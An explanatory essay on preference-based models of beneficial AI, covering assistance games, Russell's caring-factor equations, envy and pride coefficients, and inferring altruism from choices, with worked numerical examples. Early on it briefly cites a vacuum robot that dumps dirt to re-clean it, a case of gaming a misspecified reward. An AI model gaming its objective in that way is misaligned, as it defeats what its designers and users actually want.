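# How preference-based models of beneficial AI treat altruism, envy, pride and self-sacrifice

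## What do preference-based models of AI ask a machine to maximise?

Preference-based models of beneficial AI are proposals for machines whose only goal is to give people what they prefer. They draw on the assistance game, which computer scientists developed as a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person without knowing at first what that person wants. They also draw on preference utilitarianism, the view, developed by economists and moral philosophers, that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. Both approaches have to account for people's preferences about one another.

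Suppose Bob asks an AI assistant to plan his finances. He has saved enough for a comfortable retirement, and he wants a large part of the money to go to his sister Alice. The assistant can easily work out how the gift would change both their bank balances, but it is harder to say whether the gift is a benefit or a loss to Bob. If Alice's gain is part of what is good for Bob, giving her the money may be the best plan for him. Otherwise, the assistant is helping its principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) make himself worse off.

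### The assistance game

In what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the standard model of AI, a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it. But people write down the wrong objective. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. One remedy is to have the machine infer the objective from what people do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simple version. A robot that watches someone get coffee every morning and copies the goal it infers will pursue coffee for itself, when it should be fetching coffee for the person. The technique also assumes that the person acts efficiently, as though nobody were watching, which rules out actions meant to teach the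 robot.

Their alternative, which researchers now call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the state of the world and a parameter, θ (theta), are drawn at random. θ encodes what the human wants, and only the human observes it. The robot has a prior, a probability for each value θ might take. In each round, both players observe the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ. The world moves to a new state and the next round begins. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Because the players share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, even though the objective doesn't explicitly include either activity.

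In an example from the same paper, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. If the human considers only the first round, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that interprets this as a sign that θ is near 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round but gains 3.2 in the second, because the robot has better information about θ.

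The definition does not limit θ to the human's own comfort. The reward depends on the whole state of the world, including Alice's circumstances. θ could represent the trade-off between Bob's retirement income and Alice's rent instead of between paperclips and staples, and the mathematics would not change. The assistance game therefore does not settle the question about Bob's gift. The robot maximises whatever Bob's reward function contains, and somebody has to decide separately what it may contain.

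Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, put the approach to general readers as three principles, which he meant as a guide for developers and not as laws for machines to obey:

1. The machine has one objective, to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle keeps people in control. A machine that is unsure of the objective has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the attempt to do so is evidence that the machine was doing something wrong. The third principle ties the word "preference" to something observable. In Russell's view, it is probably meaningless to say that a preference exists if it would make no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical.

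The first principle matters most for Bob and Alice because Russell uses "preferences" so broadly. If you watched two films, each showing in full a life you might lead, your preferences would include whatever made you favour one life over the other. That includes what happens to other people, and one of Russell's own examples depends on it. A corrupt official takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that observes him should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, rather than learn to take bribes itself, and it should look for ways to help him that hurt nobody else.

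Researchers developed the framework between 2016 and 2019, and it is still in use. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the video game Minecraft on an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible building goals. Human players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with the assistant's help.

### From one person to many

A machine that serves several people needs a rule for combining their preferences, whereas one that serves a single person has only one reward function to maximise. Russell provisionally treats everyone equally and acknowledges that this draws on utilitarianism. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists how to combine preferences among the open research problems, along with malicious people, goods valued for the standing they give relative to others, and the difficulty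 of comparing one person's preferences with another's.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic statement of the kind of utilitarianism that suits a preference-satisfying machine in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He added up the satisfaction of preferences, rather than pleasure and pain as nineteenth-century utilitarians had, and called the result preference utilitarianism. He based it on a principle of preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

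Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy concerns people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. The preferences they show in their behaviour may instead come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or a burst of emotion. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he mistakenly believes it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A. The same correction could apply to Bob if he is sending Alice money to clear a debt that she has already paid. But if he knows everything relevant and still wants her to have the money, preference autonomy, read literally, implies that the gift is good for him, which many people will find an odd thing to say about a sacrifice.

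Harsanyi's route to adding preferences together starts from a choice made in ignorance. Imagine choosing between two societies with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in them. A rational chooser would pick the society with the higher expected utility, and with n equally likely positions that is the average:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

For a population of fixed size, the average and the sum rank the options identically. Harsanyi also derived a weighted sum from axioms. The axioms require individual and moral preferences to meet the usual standards of rational choice under risk. They also require the moral ranking to put A above B whenever at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A. The moral ranking must then follow a sum of individual utilities, each with a positive weight, and treating people symmetrically makes the weights equal. The theorem concerns utility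 numbers, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that whether those numbers have anything to do with well-being is a further question.

### What the utility numbers mean

In everyday speech "utility" suggests usefulness, and in older economics it meant happiness. In modern economics, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes a person prefers get higher numbers. Economists' explanations rely on the preferences, which the numbers only represent. Harsanyi remarks that economists could drop the word "utility" altogether, at some inconvenience.

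Choices under risk also give information about how strong a person's preferences are. In Harsanyi's example, a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. Given those odds, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price. Such comparisons fix the relative sizes of one person's gains and losses but not the unit, because multiplying all the numbers that represent Bob's preferences by ten would not change his choices.

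The choice of units for Bob's utilities does not matter until somebody adds those utilities to Alice's. Suppose a plan would raise Bob's utility by 3 and lower Alice's by 5. The total is −2, which counts against the plan. If we restate Bob's utilities in units a tenth of the size, the total becomes 30 − 5 = 25, which counts in favour, though nothing about either person has changed. Adding utilities therefore requires a common scale, and the choices each person makes for themselves do not supply one.

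Harsanyi thought that people put each other's utilities on a common scale by imagining themselves in each other's place. For example, a family with one nut left must judge who needs it most. Such judgements assume that two people's basic reactions to the same thing are much alike, after allowing for differences in taste, upbringing and so on. He conceded that no observation can test this assumption, but argued that we make it whenever we credit other people with feelings at all. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to choose a number. An assistant that serves only Bob can avoid the problem, because Bob's own choices show how he trades his retirement against Alice's rent. But any claim about the sum of Bob's and Alice's utilities assumes a common scale.

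### Utility and well-being

A person's total utility, U, is a number that represents all of their preferences, including those about others, so it can differ from how well their own life is going. Russell calls the latter intrinsic well-being, w, which covers qualities of one's own life, such as shelter, warmth, food and safety, that are desirable without reference to anybody else's life. Russell's model connects w and U with a caring factor, the weight that one person gives to another's w.

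An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* (2016) shows how far w and U can diverge. A father sets aside resources he needs himself so that his young children will prosper as adults, long after his death. He will never get any pleasure from their prosperity, so the arrangement lowers his w, but it raises his U if he prefers it.

The gift to Alice is a similar case. It reduces Bob's income, so w falls, but he prefers the world in which she has the money, so U rises. Whether her gain is good for Bob depends on which quantity is used, and the dispute is over which one an assistant should maximise.

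The line between Bob's own well-being, w, and his concern for others is not perfectly sharp. Giving may please Bob, and that pleasure belongs in w. Some economists treat all altruism as the purchase of a "warm glow". Harsanyi thought this absurd as a general account, because parents who make great sacrifices may be happy to make them, but their main aim is their children's happiness and their own is secondary. One could also argue that caring for someone is itself part of a good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who studies philosophy because the problems are deep and who would be puzzled to hear that she does it for her own good. Her absorption in it may still be part of her well-being, and looking after Alice could be part of Bob's in the same way. Russell notes the dispute over whether w can be cleanly separated from concern for others and sets it aside, which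 is necessary for any calculation that uses the two as separate quantities.

### Kinds of preference about other people

Other-regarding preferences are preferences about how other people fare. The table sorts them by how an improvement in Alice's life affects Bob's total utility, with everything else held fixed.

| Kind | Example | If Alice's life improves, Bob's U |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Bob wants Alice to recover from an illness, for her sake | rises |
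| Sacrificial aim | Bob gives up part of his pension to pay her rent | rises, though pursuing the aim lowers his w |
| Envy | Alice earns more than Bob, and the gap makes him miserable | falls, because the gap widens |
| Pride | Bob enjoys having the bigger house | falls, because his lead shrinks |
| Malice | Bob wants Alice's business to fail, whatever happens to his own | falls |
| Moral conviction | Bob promised their father that he would split the inheritance equally, and wants to keep his word | may not change at all |

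Altruism and sacrifice overlap but are not the same. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that somebody else can have it. He acts purely for another's benefit and gives up nothing. Richard Kraut, who wrote the entry, reserves altruism "in the strong sense" for acts that people believe will reduce their own well-being. An assistant has little to worry about in the ticket case, but acts that leave the person worse off are harder to handle.

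Moral conviction is easy to mistake for altruism because both can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who returns a borrowed book on the agreed day is keeping a promise, and may not be thinking about the lender's welfare. A mother may hold back advice that she believes would help her grown son because she thinks it is not her place to interfere. Her restraint is moral, even though by her own judgment it may leave him worse off. A model that recorded only how much she cares about his well-being would misdescribe her motives.

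Harsanyi used a person's utility function to represent their everyday preferences, which favour the person, their family and their friends over strangers. He put the judgements people reach when they force themselves to be impartial into a separate function, which ranks outcomes for society as a whole. Bob's fondness for Alice belongs in his utility function. If he also believes, on reflection, that his savings should go to whoever needs them most, that belief belongs in the social function.

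### Two questions to keep apart

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the preference-based approach and splits it into several theses. Under two of these theses, a machine with one principal should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a machine with several principals should maximise the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate. A similar division is also useful to people who accept the approach.

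If an assistant serves only Bob, someone must still decide whether his utility includes his love for Alice, his envy of her, or his promise to their father. If it serves both of them, Alice's gain from a gift is already in her own utility, so including it in Bob's as well counts it twice in the total. Whether that is a mistake depends on whose utilities the assistant should add, and for what purpose. Deciding what belongs in Bob's utility does not settle what belongs in the sum. One can consistently hold that Alice's happiness is part of what Bob wants and that an assistant dividing money between them should leave that part out.

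## How does Stuart Russell's model represent caring, envy and pride?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell represents people's feelings about one another with a model small enough to work through by hand. The world contains two people, Alice and Bob, and a machine called Robbie that tries to help them both. Each person's total utility is their own intrinsic well-being plus some multiple of the other's:

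U_A = w_A + C_AB·w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA·w_A

C_AB is Alice's caring factor for Bob, and C_BA is Bob's for Alice. If C_BA is 0.5, Bob will give up as much as half a unit of his own well-being to raise Alice's by one unit. If it is 1, he cares about her as much as himself, and if it is above 1, he cares about her more.

A caring factor of zero makes a person completely selfish. In Russell's example, a selfish Alice would divert any amount of money from Bob to herself if she could get away with it, even if he ended up destitute. But if a fire destroyed some of Bob's property and none of hers, her utility would stay the same. If her caring factor were negative, her utility would rise. Russell calls this negative altruism and distinguishes it from ordinary greed because Alice gains from Bob's loss even when her own well-being doesn't change.

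Russell supposes that helping both people means maximising the sum of their utilities. Adding the two equations and collecting terms gives

U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA)·w_A + (1 + C_AB)·w_B

The weight on Alice's well-being depends on how much Bob cares about her, and her own caring factor has no effect on it. If Bob grows fonder of Alice, Robbie does more for her.

By the same algebra, each person's well-being in a larger group gets a weight of 1 plus the sum of everyone else's caring factors for them. Suppose eleven people each have a caring factor of −0.1 for Bob, and nobody else has any feelings about him. The weight on his well-being is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so Robbie can raise the total by making Bob's life worse, even though each of the eleven dislikes him only slightly.

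*The Two Genie Game* (2026), which models how people choose between AI systems, also adds an altruistic term to each user's private payoff.

### A worked example

Russell gives no numbers for his model, but a simple example shows how it behaves. Suppose Bob has 90 units of money and Alice has 30, and each person's well-being, measured on a common scale, is the natural logarithm of the amount they have. Each extra unit then adds less than the one before, and one more unit adds about 1/30 to Alice's well-being but only about 1/90 to Bob's. Suppose also that Bob's caring factor for Alice is 0.5 and hers for him is 0.

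If Bob decides for himself, he gives until the next unit would cost him as much as he gains from seeing Alice have it. For a gift of t, that point comes when

1/(90 − t) = 0.5/(30 + t)

The solution is t = 10, which leaves Bob with 80 and Alice with 40.

Robbie maximises the sum, in which Alice's well-being has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has a weight of 1. Its condition is

1/(90 − t) = 1.5/(30 + t)

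The solution is now t = 42, which leaves Bob with 48 and Alice with 72. The table compares these divisions with the starting point and an equal split.

| Bob / Alice | w_B | w_A | U_B | U_A | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 30 (start) | 4.50 | 3.40 | 6.20 | 3.40 | 9.60 |
| 80 / 40 (Bob's choice) | 4.38 | 3.69 | 6.23 | 3.69 | 9.92 |
| 60 / 60 (equal split) | 4.09 | 4.09 | 6.14 | 4.09 | 10.24 |
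| 48 / 72 (Robbie's choice) | 3.87 | 4.28 | 6.01 | 4.28 | 10.29 |

Robbie would choose the equal split if neither person cared about the other. It moves another 12 units to Alice because her well-being counts in Bob's utility as well as her own, which may be a form of double counting.

Bob's utility is highest when he gives 10 units. It falls if he gives more, and past about 21 units he would rather have given nothing. Robbie transfers twice that amount, which leaves Bob worse off than if nobody had helped, even by his own standard, which includes his affection for Alice.

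The exact amounts depend on how money translates into well-being. If well-being were the square root of holdings, Bob would give nothing, because Alice would already have more than the share he wanted for her. Robbie would move about 53, so the gap between what Bob wants and what Robbie does would be even wider.

### Would Bob be at peace with the outcome?

Robbie leaves Bob poorer than Alice because Bob cares about her and she doesn't care about him. Russell expects some readers to find such results grossly unfair. He responds that although Bob will typically have less intrinsic well-being than Alice, he may have more total utility, because her well-being adds to it. He adds that resentment would need its own term in Bob's utility, and that would be a different model. In the simple model, Russell says, Bob "would be at peace with the outcome" and would even resist a transfer from Alice to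 himself, because it would lower his overall happiness.

The comparison of the two people's utilities fits the example. Bob's well-being is lower than Alice's, at 3.87 against 4.28, while his total utility is higher, at 6.01 against 4.28. (That ranking depends on where the scale for well-being starts. If the zero point were high enough to make both people's well-being negative, Bob's concern for Alice would lower his total.)

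The claim about the transfer is wrong in this example. If Robbie hands one unit back, Bob has 49 and Alice has 71. Bob's own well-being rises by 0.0206. Alice's falls by 0.0140, which lowers Bob's utility by half that amount, 0.0070, because he cares about her. His net gain is 0.0136. The sum of the two utilities falls by 0.0004, so Robbie won't make the transfer, but Bob would welcome it. He would welcome more transfers until he had recovered 32 of the 42 units and was back at the division he chose for himself.

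The result does not depend on these particular numbers, on the use of logarithms, or on any particular caring factor for Bob. At an interior maximum, meaning a division from which Robbie could still move a little money in either direction, a very small transfer leaves the sum unchanged, because otherwise Robbie could increase the sum by moving money one way or the other. One person's gain must therefore cancel the other's loss. A selfish Alice loses from any transfer to Bob, so Bob must gain from it. The argument also extends to an Alice who cares about Bob. As long as the two caring factors multiply to less than 1, Alice and Bob would each like a little more than Robbie gives them.

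Bob does resist a transfer back in some corner solutions, where Robbie has moved all the money it can. Suppose well-being rises in direct proportion to money, and Bob's caring factor is 2. Each unit he gives Alice takes 1 from his utility and adds 2, so he wants her to have everything. Robbie gives her everything, and Bob would object if any of it came back. In this example, he objects only if his caring factor is above 1. If it were 0.5, Robbie would still give Alice everything, because her well-being would have a weight of 1.5 against Bob's 1, but Bob would want all of it back.

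Even with a high caring factor, Bob may want some money back if Robbie has not taken everything. With logarithmic well-being, Robbie never takes Bob's last unit, because Bob's well-being would fall without limit as his money ran out. At a caring factor of 2, Robbie would leave Bob with 30 of the 120 units, but Bob would prefer 40, so he would welcome some money back. This gap shrinks as the caring factor rises, so it is nearly true that an extremely devoted Bob would resist a transfer back. Bob would also resist one if an outside limit, such as a legal cap on gifts, had stopped Robbie from moving more than 10 units.

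Russell asks readers who find Bob's contentment unrealistic to imagine that Alice is his newborn daughter. The example is persuasive because many parents would put a baby's welfare well above their own. It shows that someone can be content with having less, but not everyone with a positive caring factor would be content with Robbie's division. For example, a brother with a caring factor of 0.5 would not be.

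The claim would hold if Russell's word "equilibrium" meant the division that Bob would choose himself, because Bob would then resist a transfer in either direction. But the passage defends Robbie's decisions, and the chapter's notes, where Russell gives the equations, don't define the word that way. In one of those notes, Russell compares the objection about resentment to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's arguments against policies meant to equalise outcomes.

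Bob wanted to give Alice 10 units, and Robbie gave her 42. Bob can object to this without resenting Alice. He is glad that she is better off and is not comparing himself with her, so Russell cannot set his complaint aside as belonging to a different model. Someone may still think Robbie's division is right because Alice's gain matters more than Bob's loss, but that is a moral argument for overriding Bob's preference, and it doesn't show that he would agree.

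### What people care about when they care about each other

The equations exclude any concern for Alice from w_B. This separation is disputed and hard to maintain in practice. Bell and Keeney (2009), in *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, illustrate how confusion between personal and altruistic preferences can arise when people take others' wishes into account.

Robbie could make a simple version of this mistake. Suppose it asks Bob how good each possible division would be for him. Bob is fond of Alice, so he answers with his total utility, w_B + 0.5·w_A. If Robbie takes this answer for Bob's intrinsic well-being and adds another 0.5·w_A for his caring, it counts his affection twice within his own utility. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 2 in the sum, and Robbie moves 50 units instead of 42. Bob answered honestly, so the error comes entirely from the ambiguous question.

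In Russell's equations, Bob cares about Alice's intrinsic well-being. Some economists suggest instead that an altruist cares about the other person's total utility, and they call this non-paternalistic altruism. If Alice wants to give up some comfort for a cause she believes in, a non-paternalistic Bob counts the satisfaction of that wish as a benefit to her, while the Bob in Russell's equations counts only the lost comfort.

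Russell mentions this alternative in a note and points out that it is circular. Alice's utility depends on Bob's, which depends on Alice's. Stable solutions sometimes exist, he says, but one can question the model behind them. Hori (2001), in *Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence*, works out the conditions under which utility functions of this kind exist. For two people and simple addition, the circle is easy to solve. Replacing w_B with U_B in Alice's equation, and w_A with U_A in Bob's, gives

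U_A = (w_A + C_AB·w_B) / (1 − C_AB·C_BA)

and Bob's utility has the same divisor. If both caring factors are 0.5, the divisor is 0.75, so each person's utility is a third larger than in Russell's version. Robbie's choice stays the same, because dividing everything by the same positive number does not alter which option comes out highest. In the running example Alice's caring factor is zero, so the divisor is 1 and even the numbers don't change.

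The solution fails when the two people care too much about each other. If their caring factors multiply to 1, the divisor is zero and in general there is no solution. If they multiply to more than 1, the divisor is negative, and the formula implies that improving either person's own life makes that person worse off. This is a good reason to prefer Russell's version, which gives sensible answers for caring factors of any size.

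The choice between the two versions can affect Robbie's decisions when a third person is involved. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.4 for her friend Carol, whom Bob has never met. If Bob cares only about Alice's well-being, Carol's well-being doesn't affect his utility. If he cares about Alice's total utility, with a factor of 0.5, his utility includes Carol's well-being with a weight of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). When Robbie adds up everyone's utility, Carol then gets extra weight because Bob cares about Alice.

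Russell allows alternatives to simple addition. In another note, he says that some people would rather avoid severe inequality even if that reduced total well-being, while others would prefer that nobody had preferences about inequality. A richer model could give each of them a utility function that reflects their view. He sees this as an advantage, because Robbie could then take account of the moral theories people hold without treating any of them as correct. It also means the fairness of Robbie's division would depend on how many people care about fairness, and how strongly.

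### Envy and pride

Russell argues that negative altruism is far more common than one might expect, even if sadism seems rare, because it comes mostly from envy and resentment and from their converse, which he calls pride "for want of a better word". An envious Alice is unhappy that Bob's life is going better than hers, and unhappier the bigger the gap, while a proud Alice is happy that her life is going better than his.

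Russell illustrates the strength of these feelings with a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who visited Bangladesh after a major flood. Sachs told a farmer who had lost a child, his home, his land and his livestock that he must be terribly sad. The farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. One second-hand anecdote is weak evidence of how common such feelings are, but it is a useful test case for a formula meant to represent them.

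Russell's formula, which he calls somewhat oversimplified, adds a coefficient of envy, E, and a coefficient of pride, P, to Alice's utility. Both apply to the difference between the two people's well-being:

U_A = w_A + C_AB·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) + P·(w_A − w_B)

Collecting terms gives

U_A = (1 + E + P)·w_A + (C_AB − E − P)·w_B

Russell's model subtracts both envy and pride from Alice's caring factor, which is why he says they act on Bob's welfare exactly as sadism and malice would. Alice may have no wish to hurt Bob and may only want to be level with him or ahead of him, but a fall in his well-being improves her relative position just as a rise in her own does. The overall coefficient on w_B can still be positive. If Alice's caring factor is 0.5 and her envy is 0.2, she gains 0.3 for each unit by which Bob's life improves, because her affection outweighs her envy.

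Unlike plain malice, envy and pride also increase the weight Alice gives to her own well-being. Suppose the farmer has no concern for his neighbour, and his envy and pride add up to 1. His utility is then twice his own well-being minus his neighbour's. If the flood lowers their well-being by the same amount, his utility falls. It rises only if the neighbour loses more than twice as much as he does. An equal loss can never raise his utility, however strong his envy and pride, because it leaves the gap between them unchanged. This fits what the farmer told Sachs, since his neighbour had lost more.

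The extra weight that envy puts on Alice's own well-being also leads Robbie to give her more money. If Alice has an envy coefficient of 0.2 in the original example, her utility becomes 1.2·w_A − 0.2·w_B. In the sum, her well-being now has a weight of 1.7 and Bob's has a weight of 0.8, so Robbie moves 51.6 units to her instead of 42.

A malicious Alice whose utility is w_A − (1/6)·w_B would make exactly the same choices as the envious Alice, whose utility is 1.2 times hers. But Robbie would leave the malicious Alice with about 77 units and the envious Alice with about 82. The difference is due to the scale of the utility numbers, which a person's choices do not reveal. Adding envy to a fixed amount of ordinary self-interest makes an envious person's utility numbers larger, so she counts for more when Robbie adds up people's utilities.

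Pride can stop Bob from giving to Alice even if he cares about her on balance. If he starts with three times as much as she does and has a pride coefficient of 0.2, his utility is 1.2·w_B + 0.3·w_A, and he gives her nothing. Even a coefficient of 0.125 is enough to stop the gift. An assistant that has to learn Bob's preferences from his behaviour, and sees only that he gave nothing, cannot tell whether he is proud or never cared much about Alice.

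If Alice and Bob are equally envious or proud, the effects cancel in Robbie's sum, because whatever Alice gains from the difference between them, Bob loses. The weights return to what they were, and Robbie again moves 42 units. Russell describes competition for positional goods in similar terms. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced that term in 1977 for goods that people value partly because they are scarce or better than other people's, which can be anything from a car to an accent. Alice cannot improve her relative position without worsening Bob's, so competing for these goods resembles a zero-sum game, although people spend vast sums on it.

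Russell notes that the formula is too simple in one respect, because people usually envy what they can see, such as possessions and status, rather than well-being itself. If Bob works himself to exhaustion to buy a large house, Alice sees the house but may not see the exhaustion. She may then wear herself out to match a neighbour whose life is no better than hers. Russell attributes the self-defeating habit of "keeping up with the Joneses" to this focus on what is visible. A machine that took this into account could sometimes reduce Alice's envy by giving her a more accurate picture of Bob's life, without changing how much money anyone has.

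The formula also treats envy and pride as the same thing. The envy term, −E·(w_B − w_A), equals E·(w_A − w_B), which has the same form as the pride term. So an envious Alice who overtakes Bob starts to enjoy her lead, and only the total of E and P affects the result. It would be more realistic for envy to apply only to the person who is behind and pride only to the person who is ahead. Suppose each unit of difference in well-being hurts the person behind by 0.25 more than it pleases the person ahead. In the running example, once Alice is ahead, the weights on her and Bob's well-being are 1.25 each, so Robbie stops at the equal split of 60 and 60. In this version, envy prevents the outcome that Russell thought readers might find unfair. Whether envy makes Robbie's division more or less equal therefore depends on a detail that Russell's simple formula leaves out.

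### Zeroing out negative altruism

A machine that represents Alice's envy and maximises her utility will act on that envy for her, though it does not become envious itself. Russell addressed this in *Provably Beneficial AI*, his slides for a talk, which list ways in which real humans complicate the theory. Under the heading "Nasty", he wrote: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". He gave the talk on 5 January 2019, according to the conference schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019).

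Russell is more hesitant in *Human Compatible*, published that October. He sides with Harsanyi on leaving sadistic and malicious preferences out of the sum, which seems to him one area where designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". On envy and pride, he says only that "we might propose" giving them little or no weight, then gives reasons for doubt. These feelings are so widespread that ignoring them could have large effects, which designers would need to think through. They may also be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others. He cites social identity theorists, who argue that self-esteem consists partly of a person's standing within a group and the group's standing among other groups. The slide may have had no room for these doubts, so their absence from it is weak evidence that he changed his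 mind.

The instruction is also ambiguous when someone's feelings are mixed. Suppose Alice's caring factor for Bob is 0.3 and her envy and pride add up to 0.5, so that her utility is 1.5·w_A − 0.2·w_B. Bob's caring factor for her is still 0.5. If Robbie counts everything, it moves about 56 units from Bob to Alice. If a designer told Robbie to replace only the negative coefficient, −0.2, with zero, Robbie would move 50 units, because the extra weight that envy and pride put on Alice's own well-being would remain. If the designer instead removed envy and pride altogether, Alice's utility would be w_A + 0.3·w_B. Robbie would then move about 34 units, because that extra weight would be gone and envy would no longer offset Alice's caring for Bob.

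Removing envy and pride altogether is closer to the slide's proposal, and it treats Bob better. But Robbie would need separate figures for Alice's affection and her envy, and Russell warns that it is hard to tell an Alice who cares a lot and is also envious from one who cares only a little and isn't envious.

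## Can an assistant learn how much a person cares about others?

An assistant has to infer a person's caring factor from what the person does, as the robot in an assistance game infers θ. The simplest evidence is whether the person will make a sacrifice. If Bob gives up one unit of his own well-being to bring Alice a gain of g units, and has no other reason to do so, her gain must be worth at least one unit to him, so his caring factor is at least 1/g. If he turns the offer down, it is at most 1/g.

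Economists collect this kind of evidence with the dictator game, in which one player decides who gets what and the other has to accept it. Suppose Robbie offers Bob two such choices, with sums so small that an extra dollar adds the same amount to either person's well-being. In the first, Bob can take $10 and leave Alice with nothing, or take $8 while Alice gets $6. He takes the $8, giving up $2 so that she gets $6, so his caring factor is at least 1/3. In the second, he can take $10 and leave her with nothing, or take $7 while she gets $5. He takes the $10, refusing to give up $3 for her $5, so his caring factor is at most 0.6.

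These bounds assume that Bob never makes a mistake. A more forgiving method, which Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use to model how people judge one another, starts with a probability for every possible set of motives. Each choice then raises the probability of the motives that made it likely. The chance that a person picks option A over option B is

e^(U(A)/τ) / (e^(U(A)/τ) + e^(U(B)/τ))

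where τ, the temperature, measures how erratic the person is. Suppose Robbie thinks Bob's caring factor is 0, 0.5 or 1, with equal probability, and τ is 1. A selfish Bob loses $2 worth of utility by taking the $8, so he would do it only 12% of the time. At a caring factor of 0.5 he would do it 73% of the time, and at 1 he would do it 98% of the time. The table shows how Robbie's beliefs change, in rounded figures.

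| Bob's caring factor | At the start | After he gives up $2 to bring Alice $6 | After he refuses to give up $3 to bring her $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 7% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 40% | 66% |
| 1 | 33% | 54% | 17% |

Stanley and colleagues tested the method on 945 simulated pairs. In each pair, one program chose between random payoffs and the other estimated the chooser's altruism. After 24 rounds, the estimates had a correlation of 0.886 with the true values. The correlation was above 0.92 for the least erratic choosers and roughly 0.8 for the most erratic. Altruism was the only social motive in this simulation, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish altruism from envy.

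With larger sums, Robbie also needs to know how money translates into well-being. In the running example, Bob gives Alice 10 units, which leaves him with 80 and her with 40. If well-being is the logarithm of money, his caring factor is 40/80, or 0.5. If Robbie wrongly assumed a square root instead, it would infer 0.71 from the same gift and might then give away money that Bob wanted to keep.

### Why choices cannot separate caring from envy

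Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.6 for Bob and an envy coefficient of 0.2. By Russell's formula, her utility is 1.2·w_A + 0.4·w_B. A different Alice, with a caring factor of 1/3 and no envy, has a utility of w_A + (1/3)·w_B. The first Alice's utility is always 1.2 times the second's, so they would make the same choices in every situation, including between gambles. Each would give up one unit of well-being for Bob only if it brought him at least three.

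Many other combinations fit the same behaviour, such as a caring factor of 1 with an envy coefficient of 0.5. More observations would not help Robbie decide between them, because Alice would behave the same way in every new case whichever combination was true of her.

The difference matters when a designer tells Robbie to ignore envy. The first Alice's utility then becomes w_A + 0.6·w_B, while the second's stays at w_A + (1/3)·w_B. If Bob has 90 units and Alice has 30, and his caring factor for her is 0.5, Robbie should move about 28 units to the first Alice or about 34 to the second, but it cannot tell which Alice it is serving.

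One might hope to do better with a formula that distinguishes being ahead from being behind. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, treat them separately. In their model, the utility of a player with payoff x_i, facing one other player with payoff x_j, is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead, which many researchers call guilt. A player who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player who is behind and has an α of 4 will pay a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero and no larger than α. They believe some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out because such people have almost no effect on the experiments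 they discuss.

The formula has no separate term for caring, so a player who is behind would never pay to help the one in front. If we add Russell's caring factor, C, the utility becomes

- (1 + α)·x_i + (C − α)·x_j when the player is behind, and
- (1 − β)·x_i + (C + β)·x_j when the player is ahead.

Robbie can learn from the player's choices how much the player would give up, in each position, for each dollar the other person gains. These two ratios are (C − α)/(1 + α) and (C + β)/(1 − β). They aren't enough to determine the three unknowns C, α and β, as these two people show.

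| Person | C | α | β | Ratio when behind | Ratio when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate and envious | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Less affectionate, with some guilt | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

The first person's utility is again 1.2 times the second's everywhere, so the assistant cannot distinguish the two people by their choices, even when an option would move the chooser from behind to ahead.

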